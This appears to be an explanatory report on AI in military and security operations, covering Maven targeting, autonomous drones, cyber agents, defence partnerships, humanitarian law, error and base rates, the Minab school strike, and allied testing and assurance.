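# AI in security operations: the risks, and what defence partnerships do to reduce them

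## What AI does in security operations, and who cooperates on its risks

Security operations are the military, intelligence and protective work of a state, from choosing targets in a war to guarding a base in peacetime. Artificial intelligence (AI) was first used in this work mainly to sort images and sensor data. The Pentagon began its best-known programme of this kind, Project Maven, in 2017. By 2026 the US military was using Maven's successor to choose targets in Iran, Ukrainian units were flying drones that steer themselves for the last stretch of the flight, and the US Army was assigning tasks on its networks to software agents.

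States rarely do this alone. They buy the software from companies, pool data and systems with allies and, in a few cases, talk to rivals about limits. A defence partnership is an arrangement between governments, or between a government and a company, to develop, share, test or use defence technology. These partnerships spread military AI, and some also try to make it safer.

### Four current uses

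A decision-support system sorts information or recommends actions to a person who formally decides. The most prominent is the Maven Smart System, which the US government owns and the American software company Palantir develops. Its inputs include intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The software merges them on one screen (intelligence fusion) and marks objects as candidates for attack (target nomination). NATO, the Western military alliance, runs its own version. According to 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on The Times, the software also proposes courses of action after working out which forces are nearest, how long they would need to strike and how much fuel they would use.

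Pentagon officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, later credited the system with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). These figures come from officials who promote the system, and they measure the pace of strikes but not how many targets the software identified correctly.

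Some attack drones use a different kind of AI, which steers them to a target. Dozens of Ukrainian units already use the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a small attack drone made by the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test outside Kyiv in which a pilot flew the drone with a control stick and picked out a target, an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. When a red flash on the monitor showed that the drone had locked on, the pilot let go of the stick and the drone flew itself to the car. The onboard computer takes control for the last 500 metres, using a neural network (software that learns patterns from examples) that the firm trained on hours of combat footage. The design counters jamming, because the drone no longer needs its radio link to the pilot over that distance.

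Monitoring and warning systems watch a place and alert someone when something changes. *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* (UK government, 2026) announces a pilot at a British defence site that turns buried fibre-optic cables into an AI-enabled sensor, to protect bases from protesters and from hostile actors gathering intelligence. Sensors of this kind generally send laser pulses down the fibre. Footsteps or digging disturb the fibre very slightly, which changes the light that scatters back, and the timing of that light shows where the disturbance is. Software then has to distinguish intruders from animals and passing vehicles.

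The pilot combines Ukrainian data with sensors from the Bristol firm Sintela. Steven Murdoch, a computer scientist at University College London, told the Hungarian news site Qubit (*Ukrán háborús adatokat vásárol a brit védelmi minisztérium*, 2026) that such sensors have existed for decades and that he was not sure the Ukrainian data would improve them. His doubt looks reasonable, because the government describes the database that Britain is gaining access to as holding camera and infrared images of tanks, artillery, infantry and drones, whereas a buried cable registers vibration. Ukrainian records of Russian sabotage, if Britain receives them, might be more relevant.

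General-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, have spread fastest. The Pentagon's portal for them, GenAI.mil, had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini there at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Much of that use is presumably office work. AI agents go further, carrying out tasks over many steps with tools such as networks, code and files. US Army Cyber Command, which runs, defends and attacks networks, started in April with agents for a handful of roles. By October it was planning an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents (MeriTalk, 2026, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*).

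AI appeals to security operations teams because it saves time. An officer of the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force said one agent cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Military planners also want to save time on targeting, and Tucker (2026) reported on an agent for this in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, intends to have agents defending energy, water and health networks within five years, according to Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years*.

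### Decision-support systems, autonomous weapons and agents

These three differ in what happens to the output. A decision-support system gives its output to a person, as a marked object or a proposed option, and nothing follows until that person acts. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Whoever activates it may therefore not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where, as the Turkish news outlet Anews points out. An AI agent also acts, but in software, where it may read files, run code or change network settings. How much harm it can do depends on the access its operators have given it.

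The categories fit functions better than products. In the test near Kyiv, the Lupynis was not an autonomous weapon, because the pilot chose the car. But Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, says the same family of technology can also choose a target by itself. Мартищенко covers Ukrainian forces' use of AI in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Now without an operator"), and the title suggests that some drones already do this. A title is weak evidence of who chose a target, however, and Anews notes that public information often leaves unclear what part humans played in individual attacks.

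Not every military drone is a weapon. In a British Army trial described in the UK government's *AI-powered drones to detect explosive threats and protect military personnel*, small drones gathered sensor data over replica mines, and soldiers used AI tools to locate and identify the munitions. An autonomous weapon also need not contain any AI. For example, a ship's gun that fires on anything approaching above a set speed is following a fixed rule.

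A single system can also combine agents and decision support. The GenAI Task Force builds tools on Maven as well as on GenAI.mil, so an agent could assemble the options that a commander sees. The commander would still decide, but perhaps without anyone having checked the steps that produced those options.

### People in, on and out of the loop

Analysts use three terms for the level of human involvement, and Monocle's *Balancing ethics and efficiency* applies them to the current wars. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. This suits missile defence, where approving every shot would take too long. With a human out of the loop, nobody is involved after the system is activated.

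Army Cyber Command says it currently keeps a human in the loop for all its AI agents' work. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, says his staff decide task by task which checks to drop as the agents prove reliable.

The level of human control can also change within a single flight. The Lupynis pilot is in the loop while choosing the target. After the drone locks on, he is on the loop if he can still see the video and call the drone off, and out of the loop if jamming has cut the link. The designers expect that last case, since they built the drone to survive jamming.

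All three terms describe a person's place in the process but not the quality of their judgement. Monocle raises the same worry about Israel's targeting systems in Gaza, where speed can reduce the time for verification. Maven's rate of one target every four minutes does not show whether officers have enough time to verify targets, because many officers share the work and nobody has published how long each spent on a target.

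### Five kinds of partnership

How firmly a partnership binds its members depends largely on who they are. Two allies can choose anything from a legally binding treaty to a memorandum of understanding, which governments usually treat as a political promise. The British government announced its August 2026 AI partnership with Ukraine, which produced the cable pilot, as a "deal" without stating its legal form.

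NATO's founding treaty binds its members to defend one another, but they make decisions by consensus, and the alliance's technical standards apply in each country only once that country adopts them. NATO also buys systems itself. It ordered its version of Maven from Palantir in March 2025 without competing bids, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, in *Американският изкуствен интелект, който преобразява НАТО в по-опасна военна машина*. On 30 June 2026, NATO announced that the system was fully operational. Actualno interprets this to mean that Maven may run on the alliance's secret network, but not necessarily that every data feed is connected and every user trained. It adds that Maven's outputs at NATO are proposals that commanders do not have to follow.

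Multilateral forums include far more states and usually require less of them. REAIM, a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, includes companies and academics as well as governments, and its documents call for action but are not binding. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons can go further because its protocols, one of which bans blinding lasers, bind the states that accept them. But its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new rule. In November 2026 they gave a group of experts two more years to work on autonomous weapons and left open whether the result will be binding.

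Arrangements between rivals are only loosely "partnerships", because rivals share no technology. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, though an investor quoted in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (The Straits Times) doubted that the text defined an "incident". In November, President Trump and President Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), and such understandings last as long as both leaders find them useful.

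Courts can enforce contracts between governments and companies. These contracts set price, delivery and sometimes permitted uses, and the parties can disagree over the permitted uses. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the AI developer Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to relax guardrails against fully autonomous lethal uses. In all these examples, the strongest commitments concern mutual defence, supply or a few particular weapons, while the texts that address the risks of military AI in general are voluntary.

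### The law that already applies

Armed forces that use AI in a war are still bound by international humanitarian law, the rules on how parties to a conflict may fight. Three of its rules matter most for targeting. Distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precautions require attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

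Software affects compliance with each rule differently. An image classifier can help with distinction by recognising a tank, but it is much less help in recognising a soldier who is trying to surrender. Proportionality requires weighing lives against military gain, and there is no set of correct answers on which to train a model. The duty to call off an attack presupposes that somebody still can, so the last 500 metres of the Lupynis's flight matter legally as well as technically. Responsibility stays with people throughout. REAIM's 2026 text, *Pathways to Action*, places it on states and individuals "rather than machines and algorithms".

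These rules are also customary law, so they bind every state, whatever treaties it has joined. But they apply only in armed conflict. In peacetime, domestic law and human rights law govern the use of a cable that detects protesters at a British base.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, also requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own review and need not publish the result, and no outside body checks it.

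Article 36 binds the more than 170 parties to the Protocol, including Britain, Ukraine, Russia, China and every NATO member except the United States and Turkey. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, though it reviews its weapons under Pentagon policy. Israel, India and Pakistan are not parties either. Lawyers disagree over whether customary law obliges non-parties to review new weapons. *Pathways to Action* avoids the question by calling for legal reviews consistent with each state's "applicable international legal obligations", wording that non-parties can accept.

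AI makes it harder to decide what a review should cover. Targeting software falls between an armed drone, which is plainly a weapon, and an office chatbot, which plainly isn't, so states could reasonably disagree over whether it counts as a means or method of warfare. Software can also change after a review. The British mine-detection trial showed that operators could quickly retrain their models to recognise new threats, and if a weapon's software changes that easily, a review of last month's version may not cover this month's.

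### The risks that states name

*Pathways to Action*, which came out of the 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, lists four risks of military AI: miscalculation, bias, loss of control and escalation. Miscalculation and bias lead to errors such as a wrong target or a false alarm. Loss of control means either that people still approve actions but no longer judge them, or that a system acts outside the authority its operators gave it. Escalation means that a conflict widens or intensifies, sometimes because one side reads an action as more hostile than the other intended.

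Dependence on suppliers should be added to the four because partnerships, including those that governments form to make AI safer or more effective, can create it. A state that uses another country's software to plan its operations needs the supplier, and perhaps the supplier's government, to keep the software running. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), published by the International Centre for Defence and Security, an Estonian think tank, concludes that European allies must be able to use AI in defence without the United States.

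## Error: how AI systems misidentify targets and threats

Miscalculation and bias, two of the risks that states listed at A Coruña, cause harm through error, meaning a wrong output that people or machines act on. If software labels a tractor as a tank, an analyst who rejects the label loses a minute, but if nobody rejects it, a crew may bomb the tractor. Systems can also miss real threats, as when a warning system classes an attack drone as a bird and nobody at the base takes cover.

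### Where wrong outputs come from

The oldest source of misidentification is stale data, records that were correct when entered but no longer are. It can cause errors without any AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Planners had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases that should have caught the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. Fusion software can make such records harder to notice. A ten-year-old label may appear beside a satellite image taken that morning, and the screen won't show the label's age unless the designers chose to include it.

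Poor sensor input is a second source of error. Smoke, darkness and distance degrade the image, and a car may fill only a few dozen pixels of a drone's video. Many classifiers can assign only the categories they were trained on, so they give a blurred bus the closest label, even if the match is poor, and attach a confidence score.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the conditions in which people use it. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an example from an experimental program for recognising missiles. Its developers had trained it on images of a single missile from an oblique angle. On images of several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time, while its own scores indicated 90% confidence. Such a score reflects how well an image fits patterns from the training data, so it can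 be far too high when the image is unlike that data.

Bias in training data is a lasting skew in the examples or their labels. Suppose analysts labelled thousands of military trucks but hardly any civilian ones, because nobody asked them to. A model trained on their work will tend to treat a truck as military. Collecting newer images does not help if the same analysts label them the same way, so bias can survive retraining that would fix a simple case of distribution shift.

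Language models produce invented or unsupported statements, which engineers call hallucinations. In OpenAI's April 2025 tests, its o3 model made invented claims in answers to 33% of a set of questions about public figures, roughly double the rate of the older o1. Newer models may do better, but a single invented unit or date in a summary of intelligence reports can mislead its reader, who cannot tell from fluent prose which sentence lacks a source. Language models are already used in targeting work. According to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, Anthropic's model Claude does not directly create targets, but it works with Maven to identify points of interest for military intelligence officers.

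All of these can happen without an enemy's help, though an attacker can also corrupt training data on purpose.

### How far accuracy falls in unfamiliar conditions

Developers usually measure accuracy on test images that resemble the training images, so the published figure is close to a best case. In *Roboflow100-VL* (2025), Robicheaux and colleagues gathered 100 collections of images containing objects and camera types that are rare on the internet. They used these to test general-purpose detectors, which find cars and pedestrians well in ordinary photographs. On some of the medical scans, the detectors scored below 2% without first seeing any examples. Medical scans are very different from drone video, but thermal and radar images also differ from the photographs on which such models mostly learn, so a general detector is likely to be less accurate on them.

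Language models can lose accuracy after a much smaller change. For *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in medical exam questions with "none of the other answers". This changed the familiar pattern of the questions but not the medicine. All six models did worse, and the largest drop was from about 80% to about 42%. The models designed to reason at length before answering lost much less. Developers have since replaced all six models, so the sizes of the drops are out of date.

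Published figures for military systems are scarcer and older. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and that Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in snow. Developers have had more than two years to improve Maven, and the Pentagon may have better numbers that it keeps secret.

War also causes distribution shift because enemies adapt. An enemy who learns that software looks for tank turrets will cover the turrets, build decoys or move the guns onto civilian lorries. A hospital scanner has no such opponent, so there is reason to expect accuracy to fall further in combat than on a benchmark, and reason for allies to run joint trials in field conditions.

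### Why most alerts can be false

Even a system that is as accurate in the field as in the laboratory can be wrong in most of its alerts. Suppose it monitors 10,000 objects, of which 50 are real targets, and it finds 95% of the targets but wrongly flags 1% of everything else. On average, it flags 47.5 of the 50 targets and 99.5 of the 9,950 harmless objects. That makes 147 alerts, of which about 32% are correct. An officer who hears "95% accurate" and assumes that a given alert is 95% likely to be right has confused the share of targets that the system finds with the share of its alerts that are correct.

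The share of correct alerts depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of real targets among everything the system looks at. Writing *p* for the base rate, *d* for the share of targets found and *f* for the share of harmless objects wrongly flagged:

share of alerts that are correct = *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The same system gives very different results as targets become rarer.

| Real targets among 10,000 objects | Targets flagged | Harmless objects flagged | Share of alerts that are correct |
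|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 95 | 83% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 99.5 | 32% |
| 5 | 4.75 | 100 | 4.5% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 100 | 0.9% |

The top row might describe armoured vehicles on a front line, and the bottom row a quiet British base where a cable sensor monitors for intruders. After dozens of false alarms in a row, guards can reasonably start to ignore the cable. So a system that worked well on the battlefield may be nearly useless in a city, where civilian objects far outnumber military ones, even if its accuracy hasn't changed.

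If the system found all 50 targets, the share of correct alerts would rise only from 32% to 33%. Cutting false alerts would raise that share far more, but for nine in ten alerts to be correct, the system could wrongly flag only about one harmless object in 1,900, compared with one in 100 now.

A second check also helps if it is independent. Suppose a different sensor with the same error rates examines each of the 147 alerts. It would confirm about 45 of the real targets and only one of the harmless objects, so 98% of the confirmed alerts would be correct, but it would miss two more targets. This assumes that the two checks fail for unrelated reasons. If both consult the same out-of-date database, the second check will approve the same objects that the first one got wrong.

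### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, at least one American Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story in the Straits Times, reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, and calls the strike the deadliest US targeting error of the century for children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to the Californian broadcaster KEYT. A UN fact-finding mission counted at least 178 civilians killed in the Minab strike and another that day on the city of Lamerd. It attributed 22 of the deaths to Lamerd, which leaves at least 156 for the school.

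The Pentagon has investigated the strike but published nothing, so the public knows its findings only through officials who spoke anonymously to reporters. The UN mission has published its report. News organisations have added satellite images, video and missile fragments that anyone can examine.

The best-supported fact about the Minab school strike is that the missile was American. The Trump administration first tried to blame Iranian forces. Weapons analysts then identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cites two US officials who said that a preliminary US military inquiry had reached the same conclusion by 11 March. The administration has since neither disputed nor formally accepted responsibility.

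#### The age of the data

US intelligence had once listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that runs much of Iran's military. An IRGC naval compound was still next door on the day of the strike. The school had been open since 2016, according to the UN mission. By 2017, commercial satellite images showed that it was walled off from the compound and had separate entrances, and images from 2018 showed a football pitch and bright murals. This part of the record is firm because the images don't depend on any official's account.

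The reason the old label survived is less certain. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, officials familiar with the investigation said an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Others reviewed the building in later years without correcting the entry. The New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had long given Iran's navy lower priority than Iran's missiles, China and North Korea, which may explain why nobody hurried to update the entry for a naval site.

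#### What Maven did

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that nobody has produced evidence that Maven misread an image of the school or that software chose to attack it. It adds that Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), says people kept the final authority over what to strike.

Officials told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM staff relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir answered that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts can be true, because Maven could have worked as designed while its users relied on a check it did not perform.

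Maven's effect on pace may matter more. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and people familiar with the Pentagon's review said that Maven cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. A list of 1,000 targets that was 99% correct would still contain ten mistakes. Stale data can kill without any AI, as it did in the embassy bombing in Belgrade, so an error like this one could have happened without Maven. But without it, planners would probably have had to strike fewer sites on the first day or take longer to prepare the list, and either would have left more chances to look at the school.

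#### Which human checks failed

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said the order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise targets. They also said the Pentagon had cut the teams that map where civilians live and work, and that no member of those teams reviewed the Minab site. The Public's Radio reported that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had scaled back the office responsible for preventing civilian harm soon after he took the post in 2025.

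CNN's sources gave a different account of the warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* summarises their claim that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff repeatedly ignored them for the sake of "expediency". This is hard to reconcile with the account that staff trusted the software to warn them. Both could be true if the platform flagged an entry's age but could not show what had changed, because the 2019 note was in another system. This explanation is a guess, and only the Pentagon's report could settle the question.

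The right fix depends on whether any warning appeared. If none did, better software is a sensible remedy. Palantir has since added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that should disqualify it, and a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that these have already found some anomalies. If people dismissed warnings, more warnings will achieve little unless commanders also allow time to act on them.

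#### The UN finding and the American reply

The mission published its findings on 17 September. It concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", so the missile had not strayed from the compound next door. This does not establish that the planners knew the building was a school. The mission faulted the United States for failing to update its databases and to confirm that the building was a military objective. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* reports that the mission considered this worse than negligence, because US forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. The mission classed the strike as an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime.

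The mission drew on satellite images, photographs, video and interviews with 73 people, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). Its standard of proof was "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than a criminal court requires, and its findings are not binding. The physical facts easily meet that standard. Recklessness is harder to establish because it depends on what particular people knew. CNN's account of ignored alerts would support a finding of recklessness, but staff who wrongly believed Maven had checked the site seem negligent rather than reckless. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, also thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case.

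The Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report and said its own investigation was continuing. Anna Kelly, a White House spokeswoman, said the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. Neither reply addressed the evidence about the database. President Trump's most direct comment came in June, when he told reporters that "mistakes are made", according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*.

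The investigators gave their findings to CENTCOM in April. An official quoted by KEYT said the report was later delayed because the failures went back years and involved several layers, which required further examination. On 19 May Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In October, sources told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have released the report.

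The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completing it. Officials still describe the investigation as ongoing, and under the bill's wording the 30 days would not start until they call it complete.

### Does AI reduce civilian harm?

Supporters of military AI argue that it should be compared with the people who would otherwise do the work, who are often tired, frightened or in a hurry. The United States made this case to the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2018. Software does not get tired during a long shift, and it can check every proposed target against a list of protected sites. People also make terrible mistakes without AI. In August 2021 an American drone crew followed a white car around Kabul for about eight hours, then killed ten civilians, seven of them children, mistakenly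 believing that the driver was preparing a bomb.

Minab gives this argument some support. A tool that compared the target list with public satellite images might have detected a football pitch inside a supposed naval base. The 2019 analyst did notice the changes, so the information existed, and software is good at connecting scattered records. Palantir built its new tools to attempt this, but only after the strike.

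Commanders may not spend the time AI saves them on checking. In Iran, according to the officials, the assault order took that time away. Total harm also depends on the number of strikes, not just the error rate. If people make 100 strikes and err in 2% of them, two go wrong. If AI halves the error rate but makes 300 strikes possible, three go wrong. The extra strikes might save lives by shortening the war, but that is a claim about strategy and needs its own evidence.

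A convincing test would compare strikes planned with AI to strikes planned without it, on similar targets and with similar intelligence and time pressure. Because aerial video misses people inside buildings, someone other than the attacker would have to count the civilians harmed, both per strike and in total. The test should also record the threats each method missed, because otherwise a system that rejects nearly every target would look very safe. Running such an experiment in a war would be hard to justify, but armed forces could do part of it afterwards by giving old target files with known outcomes to officers working with and without the software, and seeing which group catches more mistakes.

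A Swedish trial shows that large comparisons of this kind are feasible. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. According to results published in 2025, doctors using AI found 29% more cancers with hardly any increase in false alarms, and did 44% less reading of scans. Cancer occurs in only five or six of every 1,000 women screened, about as rare as the 50 targets in 10,000 objects, so AI can help even at a low base rate. But the doctors were not competing against an opponent, they could recall a patient for another test, and the researchers could find out later who had been ill.

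For targeting, the best-known public evidence falls well short of this. In the 2024 tank figures, soldiers did better than Maven, but the figures measured recognition, not civilian harm, and did not show how soldiers and software perform together. Officials' claims for Maven in Iran concern speed. An older comparison gives reason not to assume that precise technology means fewer deaths. Lawrence Lewis, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, studied classified data on air strikes in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011 and found that drone strikes were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than strikes by crewed aircraft. At the time, American officials were praising drones for their precision.

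The Pentagon holds the records needed for a comparison for Iran, including which targets a person reviewed and how long each review took. The Senate's draft defence bill would seek to compel the release of civilian-harm investigations besides the one into Minab. Those files cover only the strikes that went wrong, so they could not show on their own whether AI lowered the error rate, but they might show how often the cause was old data, haste or misplaced trust in the software.

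## Testing and assurance shared between allies

Armed forces try to catch such errors before using a system in war, through testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV). Testing produces measurements, and evaluation means judging whether they are good enough. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), verification ensures that a system meets its safety specifications as designed, while validation confirms that it fulfils its purpose in its real environment without unacceptable risk. A drone could pass verification but fail validation if its specification did not account for snow.

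Assurance is the evidence, including results from test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), that justifies confidence in a system for a stated use. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, warns that such confidence is not a guarantee. It adds that assessors who find no negative evidence probably haven't looked hard enough.

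### TEVV for an imagined drone

Suppose an army wants a small reconnaissance drone that recognises vehicles and marks them on an operator's map. It first states how the drone will be used. The drone must work by day, from 100 to 300 metres up, over northern European farmland without snow. It must find at least 90% of armoured vehicles and mistake no more than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for an armoured one. An operator will check the video before anyone acts on a mark.

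According to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), the Pentagon's core rules for buying software require a test strategy but are less specific about acceptance criteria for systems whose performance varies from run to run. Supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's digital and AI office covers that gap.

Next, the testers collect test data that the developers have never seen. Neighbouring frames of a drone video are almost identical, so a model that trained on one frame will do well on the next without learning much about tanks. The testers therefore hold back whole flights and places, and if possible a whole season. They label the vehicles from records of where each one stood, because labels made from the video alone would repeat people's mistakes in reading it.

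In the laboratory, the testers run the software on these images and count its errors separately for each condition, because an overall average can mislead. A drone that finds 99% of vehicles in open fields and 60% under trees scores 95% overall if nine in ten test images show open fields. They also check the confidence scores (marks with a score of 90% should be right about nine times in ten) and try muddy vehicles, odd angles and camouflage nets to see where the software fails.

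Field trials add conditions missing from laboratory tests, such as vibration, a broken video link and an operator at the end of a long shift. Soldiers fly the drone over real vehicles while an opposing team tries to hide them. The testers record how often operators reject wrong marks, because the stated use relies on operators to catch these errors.

An official then approves the drone only for the stated use. If it did badly under trees, the approval can exclude woodland. Sending it to a desert would require new tests, because testers verify and validate a deep-learning system only for the context in which they assess it (Stanley-Lockman, 2021, *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*).

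Monitoring follows approval. *Principles into Practice*, an online tool whose makers worked with Dstl, recommends assessing performance regularly and reporting incidents and malfunctions. Operators can report false marks, but they rarely learn of vehicles that the drone missed. To measure how many it misses, the army has to place vehicles in the drone's path from time to time, or compare the drone's marks with another sensor's.

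AI software needs retesting after every update. A model that learns a new type of tank can become worse at recognising old ones, so testers repeat the earlier tests and add new ones. They also need fresh images, because developers who see their scores on the same images after each update will gradually fit the software to those images. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) calls this phase maintaining assurance and requires a written plan for it.

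Testing and assurance depend on a stated use, which a general-purpose language model lacks. According to *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025), test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) is hard to apply to such models because it requires a deep understanding of how a system works, and it was among the least common evaluation approaches in recent AI research. An army can still test a language model for one task, such as summarising intelligence reports, and approve it only for that task.

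### Why rare failures are hard to exclude

Imagine that the drone recognises every vehicle in a field trial of 300. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

A drone that fails in 1% of trials still has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of completing 300 trials without a failure. So after 300 clean trials, testers can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%.

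As a rule of thumb, a system that passes *n* trials without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if one fails. Over the 13,000 targets of the Iran campaign, an error rate of 1% would mean 130 wrong targets, compared with 13 at 0.1%.

The trials must also be independent. Three hundred frames of one tank in one field are closer to one trial than to 300. Each condition needs its own series of trials, because success in summer is weak evidence of success in winter. Covering three kinds of terrain in four seasons takes 12 series, or 36,000 trials at 3,000 per series.

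No army is likely to fly as many test flights as are needed. Testers can make up some of the shortfall with simulation, and use field trials to check that the simulated drone and the real one fail under the same conditions. This works less well for failures that the simulator's designers did not think of.

### What allies gain by testing together, and what stops them

Three armies that each run 1,000 trials can pool their results to get 3,000 trials, which one army might not be able to afford alone. To combine the results, they must test the same version of the software for the same stated use and count failures in the same way.

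Allies also gain more varied data. In a release from the Australian Department of Defence (2024), Kimberly Sablon, then the Pentagon's principal director for trusted AI and autonomy, said that the coalition was stronger because it no longer trained systems solely on US operational data. The gain should be largest where the partners' data differ most, since more images of the same training area would add little.

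Stanley-Lockman argued in 2021 that a system which performs predictably on an unfamiliar range gives allies evidence that it meets more than American test standards. At the time, the United States had bilateral test agreements with 11 countries, including Australia, Britain, France and Germany. These agreements let each side pay to use the other's facilities without setting up a joint budget.

Allies would save the most by accepting each other's test results. Under the Foreign Comparative Testing programme, the Pentagon tests allied equipment that might fill a gap, and Stanley-Lockman counts 280 of its projects over 40 years that led to purchases. Accepting a partner's results is harder for software, because the version on sale may differ from the one the partner tested a few months earlier.

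Secrecy is probably the biggest obstacle to sharing test results. An enemy could use a full list of a drone's failures to hide from it, and could learn from test images what a country's sensors can see. Companies also guard their code and training data, and *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* criticises the combination of corporate secrecy and military classification. An ally may therefore receive an overall score without the breakdown by condition that would make it useful.

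Export controls restrict information as well as equipment. Under US rules, showing a foreign engineer the technical data behind a weapon can count as an export and need a licence. In 2024 the United States exempted much of its defence trade with Australia and Britain, but it kept a list of excluded technologies.

Legal duties differ too, since Article 36 binds Britain and Australia but not the United States. A British lawyer might need to know how often the drone mistakes an ambulance for an army truck, which American testers may not have measured. Assaad, Dorsey and Renic, who edited a special issue of the *Australian Army Journal* on military AI, also mention the problem of dividing responsibility between countries that build a system together.

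Allies have no common standard for measuring how well an AI system performs. One country might count a tank as found if the box drawn by the software covers half of it, while another accepts any mark within ten metres, so the same flight would produce two detection rates. Britain's defence ministry has its own directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the Pentagon has its own instructions and guidance, and NATO set up a review board in 2022 to work on a certification standard.

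Allies could reduce the obstacles that secrecy creates by exchanging sealed software instead of data. Each country would run its partner's model on its own secret images and send back the scores for each condition. Neither would have to show the other its images, although each would learn something about the other's weak points.

### The risk of sharing one model

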